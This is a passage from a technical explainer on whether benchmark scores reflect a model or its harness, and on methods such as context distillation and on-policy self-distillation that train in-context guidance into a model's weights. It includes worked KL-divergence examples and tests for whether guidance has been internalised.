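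Harding and Sharadin's short definition is that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". In full, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does X across a range of suitable tasks whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. They suggest a behavioural test for this, which doesn't require the model to have intentions. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when only an irrelevant detail does. Suppose someone tells a model to answer "57" whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model isn't adding, since it would still answer 57 if asked for 24 + 34.

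Take X to be working out an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game and winning it efficiently. Astra did this on nearly every game with the adapter, so suitable background conditions exist. Astra therefore already had the capability during the Standard runs, when it often failed, and the adapter only made it visible. The definition also explains why the 97.1% for Opus 4.6 is poor evidence. The combination of model and harness didn't adapt to a different game, which is about as relevant a change as there could be. Sol's case is less clear, because retained reasoning helped it a great deal but 38.3% is hard to call reliable success.

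The trouble with this definition is that "some set of background conditions" sets no limit on how elaborate or expensive the conditions may be. In partial reply, Harding and Sharadin would treat very complex scaffolding as a change to the model itself, which makes the combination a new model. They also allow narrower claims about what a model can do in one deployment. But they draw no exact line between a background condition and a new model, and the disputed harnesses are borderline cases.

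Another answer is that the capability belongs to the whole system. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what the AI system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". By that definition, Astra with the Standard harness and Astra with the adapter are two systems with two capabilities, so ARC Prize and OpenAI have nothing to disagree about. This definition suits a customer buying a finished product. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. But it adds that any developer can call the same features.

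The weakness of the system answer is that it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. TNW also reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. That result applies to Opus 5 combined with Nvidia's code, so it is little help in predicting how Opus 5 would do with different code or how a new model would do with Nvidia's. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that a benchmark score partly reflects how the evaluators chose to run the test. It reserves the word "capability" for a pattern of performance that stays stable across related conditions. Astra's results with the adapter barely change with reasoning effort, while its Standard results range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the Standard scores are a much weaker basis for a claim about Astra in general.

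Capability can also be defined relative to a stated budget of help. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) does this for computation, counting a task as within a model's capability only if the chance of success under a fixed computing budget exceeds a set threshold, which rules out lucky guesses. An evaluator could extend this to other kinds of help by listing what the model receives (say, its past reasoning, a code sandbox or a strategy written by a person), what it may spend and how reliably it must succeed. For example, the same Astra weights score 99.9% for about $19,000 if the model can keep its own reasoning and summaries, and 62.7% for about $26,000 if it can keep only its notes.

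*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) applies a similar idea to single steps of a task, for models that handle images as well as text. It measures how well a model does a step when it must do the preceding steps itself, and again when the tester supplies their correct results. A large gap between the two scores means the trouble lies in the preceding steps.

Someone still has to choose the budget, and that choice can determine which results count. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 for a single run on the Semi-Private set. All twelve Astra runs cost more, so applying the limit strictly would exclude every result in the table above. Still, an explicit budget makes the disagreement clear. OpenAI thinks a model's own reasoning shouldn't count against the budget, and ARC Prize wants at least one comparison in which it does. On both this view and Harding and Sharadin's, the adapter didn't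 make Astra more capable. It did show that Astra needs very little help to play these games almost perfectly.

### Testing both models both ways

Vendors often release a new model and a new harness together, which makes the gains from each easy to confuse. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. A footnote says Astra ran with OpenAI's harness. Sol's score comes from the Standard harness, so the 92.1-point difference reflects changes in both model and harness. As TNW points out, the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a gain of 54.9 points.

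To separate the two sources of gain, an evaluator has to test the old and the new model, each with and without the harness. The scores in this example are invented:

| Invented scores (%) | Without the harness | With the harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| New model | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Gain from the new model | 25 | 10 | |

The total improvement is 40 points, from 20 to 60. If the company changes the model first, the new model appears to contribute 25 points and the harness 15. If it adds the harness first, the harness appears to contribute 30 points and the new model 10. Neither order is the right one. The harness adds 15 fewer points to the new model's score than to the old model's, which suggests the new model can already do some of what the harness did for the old one. If the new model had scored 75 with the harness, the two gains would add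 up. A score of 90 would mean the new model benefited more from the harness than the old one did.

All four tests need the same tasks and spending limits. Each test also needs several runs, because the 15-point figure combines the chance variation in all four scores.

For ARC-AGI-3, three of the four scores on the Semi-Private set have been published, and the missing one is for Sol with the adapter. OpenAI's 38.3% can't substitute for it, because that score comes from the public games and can't be reliably converted to a Semi-Private score. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet with the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the Semi-Private set. Even a Semi-Private score for Sol with the adapter wouldn't show how much the adapter can help Astra. Astra gained 37.2 of the 37.3 points available above its Standard score, so a harder set of games might have shown a larger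 benefit.

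## How is outside guidance trained into a model's weights?

The billing company wants a successor that stores money as whole cents without a reminder. Training the model on the reminder itself may not achieve this, because training a language model on a text makes it more likely to produce similar text. A model trained on "Store money as a whole number of cents" becomes more likely to write that sentence, but may still store prices as floating-point numbers.

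*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses a list of numbers to illustrate that training a model on text doesn't have the same effect as putting the text in its context. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context will almost certainly continue with 64. A model trained on the list but given an empty context doesn't expect 64 to come next, though it picks up the pattern if someone starts counting.

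Askell and her co-authors at the AI company Anthropic had written a prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Their models behaved better with it, but its 4,600 words took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens the models could process at once. They wanted to keep the effect without the prompt, and called their method for this *context distillation*.

### Matching a teacher that has the prompt

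In context distillation, the same model serves as both teacher and student. The two start with identical weights, but only the teacher has the guidance in its context. At every position in a text, each assigns a probability to every possible next token. At the start of training, any difference between their probabilities comes from the guidance. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

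The usual measure of that difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the same tokens, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · ln( p(i) / q(i) ),

where the sum runs over every token i. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose the assistant is about to declare the type of a price, and the right token is "int", for a whole number. The teacher, which has the note about cents, gives "int" a probability of 0.9. The student gives it 0.2. To keep the sum short, let "float" take the rest, which is 0.1 for the teacher and 0.8 for the student. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two values:

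- Forward KL, weighted by the teacher's probabilities: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 nats.
- Reverse KL, weighted by the student's probabilities: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36 nats.

If the student can match the teacher exactly, minimising either value takes its probability for "int" to 0.9. The choice matters when the student can't match it. Imagine a teacher that alternates between two correct ways to store money, whole cents and an exact decimal type, and almost never uses floats. Here are two imperfect students:

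| | Whole cents | Decimal type | Float | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Student A | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student B | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours Student A because it heavily penalises a student for neglecting something the teacher often does. Reverse KL favours Student B because it penalises a student for doing what the teacher rarely does. B is clearly better for billing code, since A uses floats in a third of its programs. But B has lost nearly all of the teacher's variety, which would matter in fiction or brainstorming.

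Askell and colleagues used forward KL. With C for the prompt, X for ordinary text from a large collection, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the student with weights θ, their loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

On many of the tests, though not all, the student did about as well as the prompted model. Among larger models, it also reduced toxic language by a similar amount. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues regarded as weak evidence that the student was slightly worse.

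Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalized the method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. The developer supplies a set of practice tasks, a full prompt for the teacher, a shorter one for the student, and a rule for extracting the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn. The rule can extract only the final answers, so that the student learns them without the teacher's intermediate steps.

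The experiments tested three kinds of guidance. The first was written instructions for ten language tasks. Before training, the student scored 9.0 for overlap with the reference answers when it wasn't given the instructions, because its input didn't specify the task. The teacher scored 43.4. After training, the student scored 34.7, closing about three-quarters of the gap while using one-eleventh as many tokens per call.

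The method worked just as well for worked examples. A teacher given eight examples of questions translated into SQL, the language of database queries, translated 28.2% of new questions correctly. The student's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 27.9%, while a model trained directly on the same eight examples reached only 18.9%. Eight examples are very little to train on, but a teacher with them in its context can answer any number of practice questions for the student to learn from.

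The most striking result involved step-by-step reasoning. A small model that wrote out its working got 93% of eight-digit additions right. The student trained on only the final answers, and its accuracy without any working rose from 0% to 94.7%. The gain was much smaller, from 1% to 17%, in a larger, general-purpose model, where Snell and colleagues mixed in other tasks to protect its existing abilities.

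They also found that a student can attach a lesson to the wrong cue. They trained a model to perform a particular task whenever it saw that task's number, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared only with its own kind of text, the model relied mostly on the text instead of the number, scoring 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one. Mixing every kind of text with every number reduced the score with the wrong number to 16%. Likewise, if all the billing company's practice tasks are invoices, the successor may learn to use whole cents only in invoices.

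### Training on the student's own text

Context distillation originally used text from a fixed collection or from the teacher. This is *off-policy* training, in which the student doesn't write the text it learns from. Its weakness is that the student has to continue its own text when it is in use. The teacher in the billing example rarely declares a price as a float, so its programs contain few examples of what to do after that mistake. A student that makes the mistake on line 3 has had little training in how to write the remaining lines, and it can make further errors.

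*On-policy* training avoids this by starting from the student's answers. The student writes a complete answer without the guidance. The teacher then processes the same answer with the guidance in its context and computes the probabilities it would have given at each position. It doesn't have to write anything. For a task x, guidance c and an answer y that the student wrote, the loss is

L(θ) = average over positions t of KL( student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ),

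where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. When the teacher and the student are the same model, the method is called *on-policy self-distillation*. Engineers block the training signal from changing the teacher directly, since the two could otherwise be brought together by a teacher that ignored the guidance.

For each token the student wrote, the signal is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. In the billing example, it is ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.08 for "float" and ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ +1.50 for "int", so training makes "float" less likely and "int" more likely. Gensyn, a company that works on distributed AI, applies this in its web article *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* to a short program with a single equals sign where Python needs two. When a comment about the error was added to the context, the largest changes in probability clustered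 around the faulty line, and the probabilities for the correct code changed far less.

Standard reinforcement learning is much less precise. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version, the model writes several answers to each question and a verifier marks them right or wrong. Training then makes every token more likely in better-than-average answers and less likely in worse-than-average ones. A program that fails because of one wrong character gets no credit for its correct lines. If every answer fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

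### Choosing what the teacher receives

Several groups developed on-policy self-distillation in early 2026. Their methods differ mainly in the guidance they give the teacher.

In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied a method they call OPCD to stored notes and system prompts, two kinds of guidance that many products already have. (They are a different group from the Ye and colleagues who re-tested note-taking agents.) For the notes, a model solved 30 problems and wrote general lessons from each without knowing whether its answer was right. One lesson from the maths problems was that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The researchers made 300 sets of notes, picked the set that helped most on separate problems, and trained the student for only 50 steps.

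The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three rows use notes and the last two use system prompts. Frozen Lake and Sokoban are small grid games with some of the rules left out. The safety task requires the model to recognise harmful posts.

| Task and model | No guidance | Guidance in the prompt | Off-policy distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
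| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

In every row, the student did better without the guidance than the original model did with it. Ye, Dong and colleagues point out that the student practised on problems the original model never had. Another reason is that, for the maths problems and the games, they saved the student every two training steps and kept the version with the highest test score, which favours the trained models.

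The advantage of OPCD over off-policy distillation is less certain than the benefit of distillation itself. The tests used only 128 games, so the gaps amount to four games in Frozen Lake and three in Sokoban. The medical result is stronger, with a gap of about 26 questions out of 500. OPCD also did less damage to performance outside the trained task. After training on Frozen Lake, the off-policy student lost 1.9 points on a test of following instructions, while the OPCD student lost 0.6.

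A student may be able to benefit from guidance it can't use directly. Smaller models got worse when the researchers put notes from the 8-billion-weight model into the smaller models' prompts, but improved when the researchers gave the notes to the larger model and used it as the teacher.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher feedback on each attempt instead of fixed notes. Their method, SDPO, has the model write several programs for a problem and then runs them. For a failed program, the teacher's context includes the error message, such as a division by zero on line 73, and a successful solution if another attempt produced one. The teacher then evaluates each token of the failed program. On 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched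 GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts.

The experiment held back unit tests instead of whole problems, so the 48.8% mostly measures how well the model learned these particular problems from partial feedback. The paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% is therefore unfair, because Claude hadn't practised on them. On separate test questions in science and tool use, where the teacher received only successful attempts and no error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's.

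SDPO has a model teach itself from feedback, so it helps little when the model can't use an error message to find where its program went wrong. It helped larger Qwen3 models more than smaller ones, and did worse than GRPO on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B.

He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, tried to address this weakness by training the teacher first. Their method, SD-Zero, needs only a verdict of right or wrong. In the first phase, the model answers a question, receives the verdict and revises its answer. The researchers trained the model on 6,000 examples with correct revisions. This taught it to revise, but the model also began to routinely write a long answer, question it and start again. In the second phase, a frozen copy of this model became the teacher. The teacher saw the student's attempt and the verdict, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities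 without seeing either.

Averaged over eight maths and coding tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 49.8% at the start, 57.6% after the first phase and 60.3% after the second. Most of the gain came before any self-distillation. GRPO reached 53.1% with the same questions. The second phase mattered more for reducing compute, because it cut the length of the answers by about half. The first phase also made the model much better at revising. On competition maths, a revision after the verdict now added 5.0 points to the model's score, compared with 1.1 for the original model.

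All these teachers improve on the student in some way, but a good answer isn't always good guidance. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, June 2026), the paper behind Gensyn's article, compared two kinds of guidance on the same maths problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student. In one version, the teacher received a complete reference solution. In the other, it received a critique in which a larger model, QwQ-32B, copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones.

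When the teacher was given the reference solution, it lowered the probability of almost every token, even when the student's answer was entirely correct. The reference used different notation and took a different route, so the student was penalized for its style. When given the critique instead, the teacher favored the correct steps and sharply lowered the probability of tokens at the error. The critique had to copy out the correct steps, because "this step is correct" alone gave the teacher no wording to follow.

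Across 12 attempts at each of 30 test problems, the student got 35.8% right after training with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. With so few problems, the gap between the two kinds of guidance could easily change in a repeat, and Kara and Ersoy chose the best point in training separately for each method and measure. I trust the explanation more than the five-point gap. Critiques also take more compute, as Gensyn acknowledges, because a capable model has to write a new one for every attempt, while one reference solution can serve the whole training run.

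In SDPO, adding the student's whole failed attempt to the teacher's context lowered the trained student's score from 48.3% to 44.5%. Models tend to repeat what is in their context, whether it's right or wrong. This is consistent with the benefit of copying the student's steps, because Kara and Ersoy's critique leaves out the wrong step, so the teacher has only good steps to repeat.

The teacher's stability also matters, because a teacher that uses the student's latest weights gets worse with every bad update to the student. In OPCD, this arrangement scored 18.8% on Sokoban, against 53.9% with a frozen teacher. SDPO's training eventually broke down in the same way. A frozen teacher fixed the problem and brought the student to 48.8%. A teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's did about as well, at 49.3%, and one that mixed the current teacher with the original reached 50.6%.

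### Why practice with feedback may not improve the first answer

Engineers could also skip the teacher and train the model in conversations where it receives feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (February 2026), Song, Chen and colleagues found that this doesn't work as one might hope.

The student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered a question, received a written critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and tried again. In the ordinary version of this training, GRPO rewards the model for correct answers on both attempts. The researchers then compared the trained model's first attempts, made without a critique, with those of a model trained on single attempts without critiques. They also tried two new training objectives, self-distillation and *feedback modelling*. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about people who always lie or always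 tell the truth. The models for the two maths tests trained on a separate set of problems.

| First-attempt accuracy (%) | Before training | GRPO, single attempts | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
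| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

Training with critiques improved the second attempt. It also improved the first attempt a lot on most of these tests, but usually no more than training without critiques did. On Knights and Knaves, the first attempt was about as good when the critique merely called the answer incorrect as when it explained the mistake.

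This happens because the reward reinforces revisions made in response to a critique. The model answers a question x with y₀, receives a critique c and writes a revision y₁. When y₁ is correct, training raises its probability given x, y₀ and c, so the model gets better at using a critique. But in the test it has only x, and the only direct training signal about answering from x alone is whether y₀ was right. The objective never requires the model to write y₁ when it sees only x.

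Binary Matrix is a large exception, plausibly because the model solved this puzzle unaided in only one attempt in a thousand, so training on single attempts had hardly any successes to reinforce. Critiques would have produced those successes. Both attempts use the same weights, so what the model learns on the second can carry over to the first, and the method may have been simple enough for this to happen.

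The self-distillation objective trains the model to write the revision y₁, which it first wrote with the critique, from x alone. Unlike SDPO, in which the teacher only evaluates the student's attempt, this method uses a new answer that the teacher has written. Song and colleagues found that two details made a large difference.

Song and colleagues compared each revision with the average first attempt. GRPO would normally compare it with the average revision, but good critiques make most revisions correct, and when all of them are correct, none is above average. If revisions succeed 95% of the time, all eight in a group will be correct about 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups, even if its first attempts are still poor. When revisions are compared with first attempts, and 30% of first attempts are right, a correct revision counts +0.7 and a wrong one −0.3. The signal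 from correct revisions fades only as first attempts improve and the model stops needing the critique.

The other detail was leaving out a standard statistical correction. The revisions come from a model that has the critique, but they are used to train a model that doesn't. Strictly, each revision should be weighted by the probability that the model would write it without the critique, divided by the probability that it would write it with the critique. That ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 10% less likely without the critique, the revision's weight is less than one in a billion, so a few unusual answers dominate the training. Leaving the correction out introduces a bias, but training was more stable and the results were better.

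Feedback modelling instead trains the model to predict the critique from the question and its own answer, alongside training on the usual rewards. Although the model never sees a corrected answer as a target, Song and colleagues argue that its first attempts should improve because a critique provides information about every failed attempt, while a reward is useful only when some attempts succeed. To predict that "the third statement contradicts the first", the model has to represent the contradiction internally, and it can use that representation when it writes an answer. Their mathematical analysis supports this for a simplified model early in training, with a fixed set of attempts. The model can also write its own critiques at inference time, which improves its answers for a few rounds before the benefit levels off.

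These gains are very large on the puzzles and modest on maths, where feedback modelling beat ordinary GRPO by about four points on MATH500. The critic was roughly thirty times the size of the student. Some of what the student learned probably came from the larger model's knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that an 8-billion-weight model could have made the same gains from its own critiques.

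### Copying revisions and copying the best of several answers

Two other methods need only finished text, not the teacher's probabilities. The first is *imitation learning from language feedback* (ILF), which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). A person writes what is wrong with a model's answer, the model writes several revisions, and a selection step keeps the one that best uses the feedback. Engineers then train the model to produce that revision from the original request alone.

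Song and colleagues treat ILF as a special case of their self-distillation objective, in which a good revision counts 1 and a bad one counts 0. Their version of ILF did worse than their full method on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. They attribute this to bad revisions contributing nothing. ILF is still attractive for a company like the one in the billing example, which has a human reviewer and may have no access to the model's internal probabilities.

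The other route starts with a harness that samples n answers for each prompt and keeps the best. In *best-of-n distillation*, engineers train a student model to produce the selected answers directly, so that it needs to write only one. They can calculate how far the student has to move from the original model.

Rank all the answers the model might give by quality, with u = 0 for the worst and u = 1 for the best, and assume there are no ties. The chance that all n samples rank below u is uⁿ. It follows that selection makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the KL divergence of the best-of-n answers from the original ones:

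KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375 ≈ 1.84 nats. If answers can tie, the true value is lower than the formula gives. For example, with a pass/fail test that half the answers pass, the true value for best-of-16 is only about 0.69 nats.

A divergence of 1.84 nats is small for a complete answer, given that the single choice between "int" and "float" accounted for 1.15. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also never more than n, so best-of-16 can make an excellent answer at most 16 times as likely. An answer that the model gives once in a million attempts therefore remains very rare. Guidance that contains new information is not limited in this way. The eight SQL examples took a model from 0.3% to almost 28%.

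### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

For a single layer of a language model, *Learning without training* (Benoit Dherin and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact way to convert a prompt into a change in the weights that has the same effect.

Most current models are *transformers*, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Within a layer, an *attention* step gathers information from the context into a list of numbers for the current token. The layer then multiplies this list by a table of weights. Call the table W. Let a be the list without the prompt, and a + d the list with it. The result with the prompt is W(a + d). The layer would produce the same result without the prompt if its weights were W + ΔW, where

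ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa).

The arithmetic is easy to check with single numbers in place of lists and tables. If W = 3, a = 2 and d = 1, the layer computes 3 × (2 + 1) = 9 with the prompt. The formula gives ΔW = (3 × 1 × 2)/4 = 1.5, so the new weight is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and without the prompt the layer computes 4.5 × 2 = 9. For real layers, ΔW is a table produced by multiplying one column by one row. The LoRA add-ons that TMEM trains during use are built from the same kind of product.

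The identity relies on some simplifications. It describes the output of one layer for one token. Many transformers also carry a copy of the list past the weights and add it back afterwards, which requires adjusting the layer's constant terms too. In a full stack, the prompt also changes what reaches every later layer, so each layer needs its own ΔW. Dherin and colleagues tested small transformers that learned simple linear functions from examples, a much simpler setting than a coding assistant's.

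The main limitation is that ΔW depends on a, which differs for every token the model processes. A prompt therefore acts like a new weight change at each token, while distillation has to find one permanent change that works for all of them. The algebra doesn't guarantee that such a change exists or that training will find it. Finding one should be easier for a note like the one about cents, which calls for much the same adjustment wherever money appears, than for a prompt whose effect depends heavily on the details of each request.

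## How can one tell whether guidance has been internalised?

Guidance is *internalised* when a model does without it what the model or its predecessor could previously do only with the guidance. The evidence for this has to come from the model's behaviour, because nobody can tell from its weights. Suppose the billing company's new model stores money as whole cents. It may have learned the rule, or it may be copying the files already open in its context or reacting to the word "invoice". The tests below are ordered from least to most severe, and a model that passes one can still fail a later one.

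| Test | What the tester does | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes the guidance away and scores the first attempt | The model still needs the guidance on tasks like those it practised |
| Return | Puts the guidance back | The guidance still adds something, or now does harm |
| Transfer | Changes the wording, the task or the harness | The model learned only the surface of its practice tasks |
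| Forgetting | Tests abilities that the training left out | The model paid for the new skill with old ones |

### Removing the guidance

The tester gives the successor billing tasks that were not in its training data, without the note or the check, and scores its first attempt. If the check stays on, a correct second attempt shows only that the model can follow a correction. First-attempt and second-attempt results can differ a lot. Song and colleagues found that practice with critiques improved second attempts but usually left first attempts no better than practice without critiques did. Existing code can also provide guidance. If a project already counts in cents, the model can copy that convention, so a fair test starts from an empty project.

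The *retained share* expresses the result as a fraction of what the guidance was worth to the old model:

retained share = (successor alone − old model alone) / (old model with guidance − old model alone)

Suppose the old assistant handles money correctly in 40% of new tasks by itself and in 80% with the note and the check. If the successor handles 70% correctly by itself, the retained share is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.75.

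If the successor instead scores 90%, the share is (90 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 1.25. A successor that learned only what the guidance added should level off near 80%, so the training probably supplied something else, most likely through the choice of examples. The company kept only the tasks that the assistant had completed correctly, and those right-or-wrong labels carry information about tax, rounding and dates as well as cents.

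A control run would detect this. The company trains another copy of the old model on correct solutions that the old model produced without the note or the check, then tests the copy in the same way. If the copy scores 60%, then 20 of the successor's 50 extra points needed no guidance. The company also needs the control when the share is below 1. If the control scored 70%, the guidance would have contributed nothing to the successor with a share of 0.75.

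Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran controls of this kind in *Harness-Zero*. Their student, Qwen3.5-9B, worked in a minimal harness that let it do little more than run shell commands. For each of three kinds of work, AI agents studied the student's failures on training tasks and built a better harness with extra tools, stored advice and automatic checks. The researchers turned that harness into guidance for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewer, which had no access to the solutions, read every step the student proposed and either passed it or replaced it with one the student could have taken in the minimal harness. The researchers then trained the student on the accepted steps and tested it in the minimal harness without the reviewer.

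| Success (%) | Spreadsheets | Tasks across several apps | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 |
| Old model with the better harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Successor alone | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 |
| Retained share | 1.63 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| Control: trained on its own attempts, no better harness | 31.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Control: reviewer without the harness's guidance | 28.0 | 48.2 | 11.0 |

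On the app tasks, the control that trained on its own correct attempts scored 50.0%, more than the old model scored with the better harness. Its "retained share" would be 1.08, even though it received no guidance to retain. The guidance therefore accounts for at most the remaining 8.9 points of the successor's gain, or five of the 56 test scenarios. On spreadsheets, the same control gained nothing, even with 713 successful examples against the successor's 487, so correctness labels can't explain the successor's retained share of 1.63.

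A mismatch in the formula probably explains why the share is above 1. The 39.0% is the small model's score when using the better harness by itself, but the training examples came from the same model with GPT-5.6 Sol applying the harness's advice for it. With that help, the student succeeded in 81.3% of its spreadsheet attempts during training. Replacing 39.0% with 81.3% in the formula lowers the share from 1.63 to about 0.26. This figure is rough because the 81.3% comes from training tasks, but it shows how much the share depends on which guided score goes into the denominator. The share also varies by chance. Two repeats of the spreadsheet training scored 43% and 49%, which would give shares of 1.5 and 2.25. A published share is therefore hard to interpret without the three scores behind it.

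Scores don't show whether the successor has adopted the working habits that the harness encouraged, so Ye, Lu and colleagues wrote automatic detectors for habits such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. For each habit, they picked out the test tasks on which the old model showed it only with the better harness. They kept the 28 habits with at least ten such tasks and counted how often the successor showed each one unaided. The average across habits was 82.3%. Pooling the published counts gives a similar figure of 80.4%, or 817 out of 1,016 cases.

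The 82.3% figure is probably somewhat too high. Suppose the old model rereads its work in half of all runs, whatever the harness. On a quarter of tasks, it will by chance reread with the better harness but not without it, and the method selects those tasks. Another run of the old model, with no new training, would then appear to "recover" the habit half the time. Running the old model again on the selected tasks would show how much of the 82.3% is due to chance.

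Recovering more of the harness's habits also did not always mean better results. Recovery averaged about 58% on the app tasks, where the score rose most, and 89% in chemistry, where the successor still scored well below the old model with its harness. In chemistry, the successor checked its answers much as the harness had required, but the harness had also supplied knowledge of reactions.

### Putting the guidance back

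A model that has absorbed its instructions shouldn't do worse when it sees them again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that it often does. They used on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, restoring the prompt after training was harmful. These are some of the cases in which one model served as both teacher and student:

| Task and model | Old alone | Old with prompt | Successor alone | Successor with prompt | Retained share |
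|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 0.84 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 1.12 |
| Harmful posts, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 0.98 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 1.23 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | −0.18 |
| Medical questions, Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 | −9.5 |

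The −9.5 in the bottom row is an artefact because the prompt raised the old model's score by only 0.2 points, and dividing by so small a number turns a small loss into a large negative ratio. In Sokoban, labels can't explain the share of 1.23, because the student learned only from the teacher's probabilities. But the successor's lead over the prompted old model is about 11 games out of 128, and some of that may be chance.

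Judging by the retained share, Llama-3.2-3B appears to have fully internalised the guidance on medical questions, yet restoring the prompt it learned from lowers its score by 9.5 points. With the prompt, it got 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without it wrong. Random sampling did not cause these changes, because the model always chose its most likely token on this task. Sampling did contribute to the changes in the games. Restoring the prompt turned 41.2% of the Frozen Lake wins into losses, but two unrelated sets of games with the same win rates would produce 47.4%. The 11-point fall in the win rate is therefore better evidence that the prompt harms performance in Frozen Lake.

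The harmful-posts result is the reverse. The prompt still added 3.7 points, even though a retained share of 0.98 seems to leave almost nothing to absorb.

Wang, Chen and colleagues trace the harm to the training objective, which trains the student to match the teacher when the prompt is absent but doesn't constrain the student when the prompt is present. The single-number layer from the discussion of prompts as weight changes shows how this could go wrong. Raising the weight from 3 to 4.5 kept the output at 9 without the prompt. Restoring the prompt makes the output 4.5 × 3 = 13.5, because the correction is applied twice. A real network has many layers and may not behave this way, but a company that upgrades its model and leaves the old notes in the harness runs the same risk.

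Their remedy, *No-Context Anchoring*, penalises the student whenever adding the prompt changes its probabilities. In 12 of the 14 cases, this reduced the rate at which the prompt turned correct answers into wrong ones. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, the rate fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. But where the prompt was still useful, anchoring removed part of the benefit. In Frozen Lake, a student with 1.7 billion weights won 86.5% of games with the prompt after ordinary distillation and 70.1% after anchoring.

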